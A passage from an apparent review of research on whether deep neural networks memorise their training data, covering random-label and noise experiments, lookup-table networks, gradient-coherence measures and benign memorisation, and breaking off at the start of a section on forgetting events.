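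The randomisation test showed that the effective capacity of standard networks includes functions that fit random labels. But effective capacity includes every function that training could produce on any possible dataset. On a particular dataset $\mathcal{D}$, training can reach only the functions in $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$, which may be a small and well-behaved subset. Arpit and colleagues conclude that a measure of capacity that ignores the dataset is unlikely to explain why networks generalise, and they propose a data-dependent measure as a goal for research.

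Later researchers developed a measure called effective model complexity. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest number of examples from a given source that a training procedure can fit with an average training error of about zero. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the researchers wanted a measure that depends on the training process, the data and the architecture together.

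The effective model complexity of the threshold rule from the counting argument depends heavily on the data. On correctly labelled numbers, the rule reaches zero training error for any number of examples, up to the limits of its numerical precision, so its effective model complexity is practically unlimited. On random two-class labels, its effective model complexity is two, because it can fit every labelling of two numbers but fails on a quarter of the possible labellings of three.

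### Easy and hard examples

A brute-force method should find all examples about equally hard. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network for a single epoch, 100 times over, with new starting weights and a new order of examples each time. For each of 1,000 examples they recorded the share of the 100 runs in which the network got it wrong. They did this for real data, random labels and noise images. (The poster by Krueger and colleagues identifies the real data as CIFAR-10.)

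Chance alone would produce some spread in these error rates. If every example had the same 50% probability of a correct answer, the error rates over 100 runs would have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and nearly all would lie between 35% and 65%. The error rates for noise images closely followed a chance curve calculated from the average success rate on those images. The rates for real data varied far more, with many examples that the networks got right in nearly every run or wrong in nearly every run.

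Arpit and colleagues infer that the easy examples fit simple patterns, which the network reliably picks up within the first epoch. That seems right, since the starting weights and the order of examples changed from run to run and only the data stayed the same. The experiment gives less evidence about the hard examples, which the network may fit later with a more complicated pattern or store one by one.

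With random labels, the error rates varied less than on real data but more than chance would explain. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks still made some use of shared patterns, and the first-layer features of a convolutional network trained on random labels supported this reading. A plausible reason is that photographs still resemble one another after the labels change. In a group of similar images, some random label will by chance be the most common, and images with that label will be easier to fit.

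Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, followed the same idea throughout training. After each epoch, they calculated the share of separately trained networks that classified each example correctly. With 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, this share was close to zero or one for most images, so the copies were learning the same images at about the same time. Networks of different designs also learned in a similar order. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet was 0.87, and ResNet-50 learned the images that AlexNet could learn before it learned others. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of photographs of small mammals, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy but no longer learned the images in a common order.

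### Loss-sensitivity

Arpit and colleagues also wanted to know how much each example influences training. When a network trains on an example $x$, its weights shift, and this changes every later update. The loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ after $t$ updates therefore depends on the pixel values of $x$. The loss-sensitivity is

$$g_x^t = \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial x} \right\|_1, \qquad \bar{g}_x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_x^t.$$

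The derivative measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the later loss, and the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of its absolute values over all pixels. Arpit and colleagues calculated the derivative by applying the chain rule backwards through the whole sequence of updates.

A model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ for input $x$, shows what the measure picks up. With squared loss $(wx - y)^2/2$ and step size $\eta$, one update on the example $(x, y)$ gives the new weight $w' = w - \eta(wx - y)x$. If $\ell$ is the loss on some other example, a small change in $x$ alters it at the rate

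$$|\ell'(w')| \cdot \eta\,|2wx - y|.$$

The first factor is how much the other example's loss depends on the weight, and the second is how much the update depended on $x$. An example has high loss-sensitivity only when both are large.

They then measured how unequally the sensitivity is spread over the $n$ training examples with the Gini coefficient, a statistic that economists use for income inequality:

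$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\bar{g}_i - \bar{g}_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{g}},$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the loss-sensitivity of example $i$ and $\bar{g}$ is the average over all examples. $G$ is 0 if all examples matter equally. If a tenth of the examples shared all the influence equally and the others had none, it would be 0.9.

For this experiment, Arpit and colleagues used 1,000 MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and a network with two layers of only 16 units. On real digits, a minority of the examples had a high loss-sensitivity, so the Gini coefficient was high. On random data, nearly every example did, and the coefficient was lower. This would be expected if a network needs only some of the examples to learn a pattern but every one to store arbitrary answers. They conclude that a network trained on real data probably does not memorise, or at least not in the way it must for random data.

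In a second version of the experiment, each of the 1,000 examples had its own class, so the network had to learn to identify every example individually, even when the images were real digits. The Gini coefficient was still higher for real digits than for noise. The inequality it measures must therefore partly reflect how the images resemble one another, and a high coefficient alone does not prove that the network has avoided memorising labels.

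They also calculated how sensitive the loss for each class was to training examples of every other class. Arpit and colleagues describe the influence as spread more widely across classes for real data, and suggest that the network was learning patterns shared by several classes. But the earlier poster describes the influence in its version of the plot as more concentrated within classes for real data, so this part of the evidence is best left aside.

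### Time and capacity needed to fit the data

A network that stored its examples independently would have more to store with each new one, while a network learning a rule would already fit most new examples. To test for this difference, Arpit and colleagues replaced various proportions of the MNIST images with noise and counted the epochs that networks needed to reach 100% training accuracy. In one set of runs they fixed the dataset at 50,000 examples and varied the number of hidden units, and in another they fixed the network at 4,096 units and varied the number of examples.

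Adding units made training faster, but it stopped helping sooner on real data, which suggests that a smaller network is enough to fit it. Adding examples made training slower, much more so when the dataset contained noise. Both results fit the idea that networks extract patterns from real data, but they don't show that networks do only that. If a network learned patterns from some examples and stored the rest, adding examples would still slow training less than it does on pure noise.

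The result for dataset size may not hold generally. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the number of epochs needed to fit random labels fell as the dataset grew. On the curve they fitted, reaching 95% training accuracy took about 59 epochs with 3,125 images and about 36 with all 50,000. They ran each setting only once, but the fall also appeared when they adjusted the batch size and learning rate to keep updates per epoch constant. Networks still fitted true labels faster than random ones, and still had to be wider to fit random labels as the dataset grew.

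Whether networks train more slowly on noise than on real data depends on the kind of noise. Krueger and colleagues reported in their workshop paper that training took longer with random labels than with real data, but less time with random inputs. Arpit and colleagues found that training took longer when they replaced MNIST digits with noise. MNIST is an easy dataset with strong patterns, which may partly explain the difference.

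Arpit and colleagues also tested how the number of units affects accuracy on held-out images. With clean MNIST digits, 4,096 units per layer already gave nearly the best result, but with noise in the training set larger networks did better, whereas classical theory would recommend a smaller one. Since even the smaller networks could fit all the training data, Arpit and colleagues suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real examples. The linear model with a million irrelevant features does the same. On CIFAR-10 the trend held for noise images, but with random labels Arpit and colleagues found no relationship between capacity and accuracy.

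### The critical sample ratio and simple patterns

To compare the functions that networks learn, Arpit and colleagues needed a measure of complexity. They chose one based on decision boundaries, the places where a small change in the input changes the predicted class. An input $x$ is a critical sample if some nearby input $\hat{x}$ gets a different prediction:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) \neq \arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le r.$$

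Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's score for class $i$, and the second condition means no pixel changes by more than $r$. They set $r$ to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is far too small to see. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that are critical samples. The measure does not depend on the correct labels, so it also works for networks trained on random ones.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $r$ is 0.01. A rule that switches class once, in the middle, has a critical sample ratio of 2%, because only inputs within 0.01 of the switch can cross it. A rule that switches class at ten well-separated points has a ratio of 20%.

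An image has too many possible neighbours to check them all, so Arpit and colleagues used a search. Starting from $x$, it repeatedly moves every pixel a little in a direction that should change the network's score, adds random noise to avoid getting stuck, and limits each pixel's total change to $r$. It stops if the prediction changes. The search can miss a nearby change of class, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio.

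On CIFAR-10, the critical sample ratio for held-out images rose during training and then levelled off, whether the network was trained on real data, random labels or noise images. The learned functions thus became more complex in all three cases. The ratio ended much higher with random labels or noise images than with real data. It rose very quickly with noise images and more slowly with random labels, but eventually reached almost the same level in both. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) gives some independent support for the measure, finding that functions with a higher ratio tended to have a higher error on a two-class version of MNIST.

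The main evidence that networks learn simple patterns first comes from datasets that mix real and random labels. Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on the training set and on held-out images with correct labels. If 40% of the labels are random, about a tenth of those will be correct by luck, so a network that had learned only the true rule would score 64% on the training set and 100% on the held-out images. To score higher on the training set, it would have to fit some of the wrong labels.

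The real networks roughly followed this course. Their accuracy on held-out images peaked while training accuracy was still well below 100%, then declined as they fitted the rest of the training set. Random labels can't help with new images, so the early improvement must have come from patterns in the correctly labelled examples. The critical sample ratio rose sharply during the later stage, a sign that fitting the noise required a more complex function. These curves show the order of events clearly, but they don't show that every correctly labelled example fits a simple pattern.

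Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, offer an explanation based on gradients. With true labels, similar images usually have the same label, so their gradients move the weights in the same direction and the network changes quickly. With random labels, similar images often have different labels, so their gradients partly cancel and the network makes little progress at first. Once it has learned internal features that group images by their random labels, the gradients align and it fits the data quickly.

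Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, made the idea of a simple pattern more exact by comparing networks with linear classifiers. Let $Y$ be the true label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the linear classifier's prediction. They define the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for as

$$\mu_Y(F; L) = I(F; Y) - I(F; Y \mid L).$$

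$I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's prediction gives about the true label, and $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is the information it adds once the linear prediction is known. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance when the network first matched its accuracy. An arbitrary classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for only 31%. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the network kept what it had learned in this phase, even when trained to zero training error. A network that interpolates its data can therefore still contain the simple rule it learned at the start.

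Other researchers describe simplicity in terms of image statistics. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) presents evidence that networks use basic statistics first and more complicated relationships later. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), researchers edited images of one class so that their basic statistics matched those of another, and networks early in training treated the edited images as members of the second class. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. But *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in natural data.

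The order is also less clear when the wrong labels are realistic. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built training sets in which 0% to 80% of the images were web search results that human annotators had judged wrong. They made comparison sets by changing labels at random. With random changes, held-out accuracy fell a long way from its peak by the end of training, as in the earlier experiments. With web images the fall was much smaller, and on a dataset of car models it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks "may not learn patterns first" on such data. Alternatively, web errors may do less damage because a wrong search result often resembles the class it was meant to show. Accuracy would then fall little even if the network did fit the errors last.

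### Dropout and other regularisers

If networks fit real data the same way they fit noise, anything that makes noise harder to fit should also make real data harder to fit. Arpit and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, using six kinds of regularisation at many strengths. These included weight decay, random noise added to the inputs or hidden units, and dropout with or without adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to change its predictions. For each setting, they compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best held-out accuracy on real data.

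Arpit and colleagues found that some regularisers greatly reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real images. Dropout worked best, especially with adversarial training. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that standard regularisers mostly failed to stop networks from fitting noise. Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of regularisation strengths, and they describe the effect mainly as slowing memorisation, so longer training might still have produced a closer fit.

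The experiment shows that a network can make good predictions on real images without being able to fit random labels quickly. It is weaker evidence about networks with zero training error, because the comparison uses held-out accuracy for the real data. A network with strong dropout could keep that accuracy while no longer fitting some unusual training examples, which are the ones an unregularised network would be most likely to have memorised.

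### Limits of the noise standard

Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks "do not just memorize real data", which leaves open that they memorise some of it. Suppose a network learned a rule for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and stored the labels of the other 5,000. Some examples would be much easier than others, training would be faster than on noise, and the learned function would probably be simpler. The network would differ from one trained on noise in all these measurements, despite having memorised thousands of labels. The experiments are strong evidence that networks don't fit real data by brute force alone, but the title *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization* makes a broader claim.

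The definition also can't be used to decide whether a network has memorised a particular example, because it compares the behaviour of networks on whole datasets. The error rate after one epoch can be calculated for each example, but it measures difficulty. The definition sets no threshold for how similar training on real data must be to training on noise before it counts as memorisation. Arpit and colleagues say that they do not formally define the term and are investigating an intuitive notion.

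That notion requires a standard of pure memorisation. Random labels do not quite provide one, because the networks still made some use of shared patterns. Noise images come closer, but they differ from photographs in many other ways. The choice of noise can even change whether there is anything to learn. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes networks trained on labels that were always wrong. Because each wrong label rules out one class, the networks learned to avoid the right answer and scored below chance on new images.

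Some differences between training runs may have nothing to do with memorisation. Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of striped patches, in classes that differed by colour and orientation. The networks learned to classify the images but did not learn them in a common order, much like networks trained on shuffled labels. A test based only on learning order would wrongly count these networks as memorising.

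A network can also hold information about individual examples while training quite differently from a network on noise. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on ImageNet with the true labels. They attached a single extra layer that learned to predict a fixed random label for each training image from the network's internal features, without affecting the rest of the network. By the end of training, this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, but it failed when attached to an untrained network. Training on the true labels had therefore made the features specific enough to tell most of the images apart. Because only the extra layer was trained to predict the random labels, the result does not show that the network used this information to fit the true labels.

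## Whether training differences show that networks do not memorise

The 2017 noise experiments rest on the assumption that a method which only stores its training data would fit real labels no more easily than random ones. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, tested this assumption by building a method that only records answers, and found that it fit real labels much more easily than random ones.

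### Lookup tables that learn by counting

The basic unit is a lookup table that takes $k$ bits as input and returns a 0 or a 1. It has one row for each of the $2^k$ possible inputs. Training counts, for each row, how many examples have the correct answer 0 and how many have 1. The trained table returns whichever answer was more common. If the counts are equal, as they are for a row with no examples, training picks an answer at random and keeps it.

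Chatterjee gives a small example with three-bit inputs and seven training examples:

| Input | Examples with answer 0 | Examples with answer 1 | Answer of the trained table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 (random choice) |
| 010, 011, 101, 111 | 0 | 0 | random choice |

The table gets five of the seven examples right. No function of these three bits could do better, because the inputs 000 and 110 each occur with both answers. Adding input bits never raises a table's training error, even if the extra bits are irrelevant, because they can only split the examples into smaller groups. With enough bits, every distinct example has its own row.

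A single table does not work well for images. An MNIST digit with black-or-white pixels has 784 bits, so the table would need $2^{784}$ rows. The 60,000 training images would fill very few of them, and almost every new image would land on an empty row. Chatterjee instead arranges small tables in layers. Each table in the first layer reads $k$ randomly chosen pixels, and each later table reads the outputs of $k$ randomly chosen tables in the layer before. Training proceeds one layer at a time, and every table learns to predict the final answer by counting. The method uses no gradients or search and, unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, needs no measure of how similar two images are.

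In the small example, two tables with two inputs each can feed a third. One reads the first and second bits, the other reads the first and third, and the network still gets five of the seven examples right. Each of the small tables lacks data for only one of its four rows, whereas the single three-bit table lacked data for half of its rows. A network of small tables is therefore less likely to depend on random choices when given a new input.

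### Results on handwritten digits

Chatterjee's main task, Binary-MNIST, is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. The network had five layers of 1,024 tables and one output table. Chatterjee varied $k$ and repeated each run with randomly shuffled training labels. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Inputs per table ($k$) | Training, real labels | Test, real labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
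|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 51 | 53 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 53 | 54 |
| 6 | 85 | 86 | 55 | 52 |
| 8 | 89 | 87 | 60 | 51 |
| 10 | 94 | 89 | 69 | 50 |
| 12 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 51 |
| 14 | 100 | 83 | 92 | 51 |
| 16 | 100 | 66 | 98 | 52 |

With 12 inputs per table, the network fits most of the random labels, yet when trained on real labels it classifies 90% of new digits correctly. Zhang and colleagues had found the same puzzling combination in deep networks. With 14 or 16 inputs per table, the network fits the real training set completely, but its test accuracy falls to 83% and 66% respectively. Even its best result here is below that of a convolutional network (98%) and the nearest-neighbour rule (97%). On a similar two-class version of CIFAR-10, it matched nearest neighbour at 63%, while a convolutional network reached 71%.

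Random labels are harder to fit at every table size. Tables need 12 inputs each to reach 82% training accuracy on random labels, but only four to reach 81% on real ones. Arpit and colleagues had found that deep networks also needed less capacity to fit real data than noise. Chatterjee concludes that such a difference cannot rule out brute-force memorisation, because it also appears in a method that only memorises.

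The argument applies only to how hard the data are to fit. Arpit and colleagues also measured how much individual examples differ in difficulty and in their influence on training, and Chatterjee did not repeat those measurements on lookup tables. A network of lookup tables would probably have easy and hard examples too, because an image that resembles many others of its class would usually match table rows where most of the training examples have the same label.

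### Whether small tables only store

One can reply that these networks do more than store their training data, because small tables force the training images to share rows. A table with four inputs has 16 rows for 60,000 images, or 3,750 images per row on average. A typical row records a majority vote among thousands of digits and nothing about any one of them. With 12 inputs the average is about 15 images per row, and with 16 inputs there are more rows than images.

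The counting argument for the threshold rule supports this reply for the smallest tables. With two inputs per table, the output depends on at most 63 tables of four rows each, which hold 252 bits in total. The network still gets 66% of the 60,000 real labels right. Matching arbitrary labels that well would take roughly 4,500 bits, so the network must be using some regularity in the digits. With 12 inputs, the tables have far more than enough room to store every label, so the count can't show whether the network uses such a regularity.

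In another experiment, Chatterjee trained networks to classify points on a grid as inside or outside a circle, given each point's two coordinates as ten-bit numbers. A network with ten inputs per table fitted the training points perfectly but did not learn the circle. A network with two inputs per table learned a slightly simplified outline of the circle and classified new points almost perfectly.

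The dispute then depends on whether "memorise" describes how a model learns or what the finished model holds. If it means recording which answers went with which inputs and reading them back, all of Chatterjee's networks memorise, and memorising can generalise. If it means holding information specific to particular examples, the networks of small tables mostly don't memorise real data, and they fit it easily for much the same reason Arpit and colleagues gave for deep networks. The second meaning seems closer to what people want to know about a network with zero training error. But even on that meaning, Chatterjee's result weakens the inference from training differences to the conclusion that networks do not memorise. Easier fitting shows that examples share some of what the model stores. Yet the networks with 14 and 16 inputs fit real labels more easily than random ones while their predictions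 on new images got worse and worse.

### Signals that single out one example

Chatterjee later came to think that deep networks search for common patterns even when the labels are random. In *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019) looked for direct signs of a lookup table inside trained networks. They translated each network into a circuit of elementary logic gates, whose internal signals are all 0 or 1. In the simplest circuit for a lookup table, each training image has its own signal, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all the others.

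One of their networks reached 91% training accuracy on MNIST digits with shuffled labels. For 54,094 of the 60,000 training images, about 90%, its circuit contained no signal with a value unique to that image. They conclude that gradient descent does not memorise by brute force even when the labels are random.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, as their own discussion of the method's limits shows. A lookup table can also check one pixel at a time, choosing each check to split the remaining images about evenly. Such a table could store every image's label with few or no signals specific to a single image. The finding rules out the simplest lookup table, but not other ways to store the same labels.

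They also measured how much each network relied on rare signals. Whenever a signal took a value that occurred for at most 64 training images, they replaced it with the opposite value. Training accuracy fell by about 45% in the network with shuffled labels, by 20% in a network trained on real labels for 100 epochs, and by 1.4% in one trained on real labels for two epochs. Before these replacements, the 100-epoch network had a training accuracy of 99.9% and the two-epoch network 97%. A network that fits real digits almost perfectly can therefore depend quite heavily on rare signals, though much less than a network trained on random labels. The figures depend on how one translates the network into gates, so they are useful mainly for comparing networks translated in the same way.

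### How many examples each example helps

The results with circuits led Chatterjee to a theory called *Coherent Gradients* (2020), which holds that gradient descent favours changes to the weights that help many examples at once. It fits examples case by case only where they have nothing in common. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski measure how far a network is from fitting its examples separately. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient over $m$ examples, the measure is

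$$C = m \cdot \frac{\|\bar{g}\|^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|g_i\|^2}.$$

$C$ is roughly the number of examples that benefit from a small step along one example's gradient, counting that example. It is 1 if all the gradients are perpendicular, because each example then helps only itself, and $m$ if they are identical. If four examples each have one feature of their own and one feature shared by all four, and the gradients for the two features are equally large, $C$ is 2.5, because each example helps itself fully and each of the other three half as much.

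They calculated $C$ on 50,000 images while training ResNet-50. With real ImageNet photographs, $C$ stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. With images of random noise, it usually stayed below 5, so the network came close to fitting each image separately. But in AlexNet, $C$ rose to 40 even on noise images. It was about 1 in AlexNet's first layer and much higher in the later ones, a difference that the single figure for the whole network did not show.

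Networks trained on photographs with random labels are further from storing each example separately. Chatterjee (2020), in *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, found that $C$ reached the hundreds when ResNet and Inception networks trained on completely random labels. If the networks had stored each image's label separately, $C$ should have been close to 1.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also changed the training procedure to block updates that only a few examples support. They divided each batch into three groups of 256 images, calculated the average gradient of each group, and updated each weight using the median of the three values. One unusual image normally affects only one group's average, so the median tends to exclude its influence. With this change, ResNet-50 could not fit noise images at all. When half of the training images were noise, it fit the photographs but not the noise. On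 real ImageNet data, it still reached nearly 100% training accuracy.

This is better evidence than a difference in training speed, because the change prevented the network from fitting noise but hardly affected its fit to photographs. Most of the fit to real data evidently doesn't depend on the kind of update required to fit noise. Still, the network's accuracy was 43 percentage points higher on its training images than on new ones, compared with 47 points after ordinary training. It must have got a large share of the training photographs right only because it had trained on them, so it could still learn details of particular images without the blocked updates.

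### What random labels teach the early layers

Photographs with random labels still have structure that a network could learn, even though the labels carry no information about what the photographs show. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether networks learn this structure. In one experiment, they trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images.

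Networks trained first on random labels often learned faster in the second stage than networks trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Part of this effect is trivial, because training tends to make the weights larger and larger weights can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, and a benefit remained.

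They trace much of it to the first layer, where each filter is a set of weights that the network applies to a small patch of the image. Patches vary more in some directions, called principal components, than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels usually get brighter or darker together. Maennel and colleagues proved that, after training on random labels, the filters have the same principal components as the data if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the starting weights favour no direction.

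The proof uses symmetry. Imagine reversing all the inputs along one principal component:

1. The distribution of the inputs stays the same, and so does the distribution of the starting weights. The random labels have no connection with the inputs, so the reversal doesn't affect them either.
2. Training on the reversed inputs produces reversed weights. The trained weights must therefore be as likely to come out one way round as the other.
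3. If the weights along two different principal components were correlated, reversing one of them would change the sign of the correlation. Since the distribution has to stay the same, the correlation must be zero.

Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 the filters still lined up closely with the principal components of the image patches. This also happened with true labels. This alignment may explain why Arpit and colleagues saw useful-looking features in the first layer of a network trained on random labels.

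To test whether the benefit came from these overall statistics or from memories of particular images, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained filters with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation. In a small convolutional network, the new filters gave the same speed-up within measurement error. They then built starting weights for three convolutional layers from the statistics of the images, without any random-label training. After 100 updates on real labels, this network's test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 updates, the figures were 56% and 53%.

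So a network trained on random labels learns something about images in general, which a table of images and labels would not contain. The network also has to store the labels, and Maennel and colleagues found that its later layers become specialised to the random-label task. In some settings, this training slowed later learning because many units in these layers stopped responding to most images soon after the task changed. Making the network wider reduced the problem.

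### Benign memorisation

Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation, because altered copies of an image give a network extra information about which inputs belong together. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) deliberately used it in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. In their networks, an encoder, such as ResNet-18 without its last layer, turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small network called the projector turns these numbers into a class.

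To decide whether a memorisation is benign, they restore the training images' true labels and classify each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar encoder outputs. They call the memorisation malign if the vote is no more accurate than with an untrained encoder. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training of the encoder | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
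|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2 |
| True labels | 83.6 |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3 |

All four trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly. Without augmentation, training on random labels almost destroyed the information about true classes that even an untrained encoder provides. This is compatible with the benefits that Maennel and colleagues found, because they measured the speed of later training, which early layers can improve. Anagnostidis and colleagues measured how well the encoder's final output groups images by class. They also tested the layers one at a time. After random-label training without augmentation, the earliest layers did about as well as untrained ones, and accuracy fell towards chance deeper in the network.

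With augmentation, the encoder's outputs contained almost no information about the random labels. A vote predicted those labels better than chance only when it used the projector's outputs, where accuracy on the true classes collapsed. The whole network therefore classifies new images at chance level, and its test error would not show that most of its layers have learned to tell the true classes apart.

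Anagnostidis and colleagues explain the result by the network's limited capacity. Random crops, flips and colour changes turn 50,000 images into a practically unlimited number of inputs. When the researchers gave every altered copy its own random label, and there were many copies per image, the network could not fit them all in 980,000 updates. It presumably can't store the copies one by one when they share a label either, so it has to recognise which copies come from the same photograph, and then needs to store only one label per photograph. The encoder outputs fit this explanation. Training with augmentation brought the altered copies of an image closer together relative to different images, while training on random labels without augmentation moved them further apart.

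A further experiment shows that the copies must come from the same photograph. Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 images and replaced the altered copies of each with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all given that image's random label. The vote was then only 12.4% accurate, compared with 54.7% for ordinary altered copies of 1,000 images. One group of cat photographs might now be labelled "dog" and another "truck", so recognising a cat did not help the network fit the labels.

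Calling this learning from random labels is slightly misleading, because the useful information comes from the choice of alterations, which train the network to treat a cropped or mirrored cat as the same thing. Training was also slow, with no visible progress in the loss or the encoder for about 3,000 epochs. In grokking, by contrast, the network fits its training data early and only its test accuracy improves late. Still, this experiment shows that a network can store a complete set of arbitrary labels in its last few layers while the earlier layers do something far more general.

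### What memorising networks do with new images

Attri and Guth tested two ideas about how memorising networks might resemble lookup tables. If a network classifies an image by finding the most similar training image, separately trained networks should also agree on new images, provided they use the same measure of similarity. If a network stores each image-label pair independently, the number of times it must be trained on an image to memorise it should not depend on how many other images are in the training set.

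For the first test they trained 20 convolutional networks on each of three versions of CIFAR-10, one with true labels, one with random labels and one with images of random pixels. The 20 networks in a group had identical data and differed only in their starting weights. Each network gives a probability for every class, and Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{m=1}^{20} H(p_m),$$

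where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities. It is high if each network is confident but they favour different classes.

With true labels, the networks' predictions largely agreed on both training and test images. With random labels, their predictions came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Disagreement on new inputs was close to that of 20 independent random choices for random pixels, and somewhat lower for photographs with random labels. These results fit well with the phrase Gu and Tresp had used to sum up an earlier comparison of networks, "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

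The disagreement rules out the possibility that all the networks look up the nearest training image using the same measure of similarity. Each network could still use its own measure, which depends on its starting weights. The disagreement is also consistent with a strict lookup table, which has no entry for a new image and could return anything. Chatterjee's tables fill their empty rows at random, so two of them trained on the same data would also disagree on those rows.

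The width needed to fit random labels is fairly consistent with the idea that networks store them. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, this width grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. Most of the weights in these networks connect one wide layer to another, so the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width. Doubling the number of random labels would therefore take about 75% more weights, which is not far from the doubling expected if each label needed its own space.

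The fall in training time as the dataset grows is harder to square with independent storage. Every epoch shows the network each image once, so the number of epochs is also the number of presentations per image. Attri and Guth fitted the number needed for 95% training accuracy with

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. The value of $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data. The table shows $a$ and the training times that the formula gives with $b = 75{,}000$.

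| Training data | $a$ | Presentations per image, 3,125 images | Presentations per image, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The number of presentations falls as $n$ grows, even for random pixels, which have no edges or textures in common. It would rise if the images mainly competed for space, and $b$ would be zero if the networks stored each pair independently. Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not store arbitrary pairs completely independently, though they have not identified the mechanism. They offer the formula as a description of their runs, not as a general law. With random pixels, the benefit of a larger dataset also depended on the training settings. When they raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, the networks failed to fit the three largest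 random-pixel sets within 100 epochs.

A less surprising reading of the formula is that the networks store each label independently after a start-up phase. Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of presentations, $an + b$, where $b$ is about 75,000 presentations, or some 700 updates at the batch size of 108. Because $b$ is nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, it may reflect a start-up phase that any network needs before it can fit much of anything. After that, each additional random label takes about 35 presentations however many there are, as independent storage would predict. An ordinary lookup table has no start-up phase, so the networks still differ from one, but storing some labels need not make others easier to store. One could test this by first training the networks on a separate set of random labels and checking whether $b$ falls. The faster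 second stage that Maennel and colleagues observed suggests that it would.

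## Memorisation tracked over the course of training

Networks can reach zero training error in different ways, so some researchers look for memorisation in the training run or in the network's internal state at the end of it. Three of their measures give each training example its own score, which the comparisons with noise could not do. Work on a phenomenon called grokking shows that a network can change how it produces its answers while its training error stays at zero.

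### Forgetting events

A network often gets a training image right in one epoch and wrong in a later one. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, call this a forgetting event. Let $a_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly after $t$ updates and 0 if it does not. A forgetting event occurs whenever

$$a_i^t > a_i^{t+1}.$$

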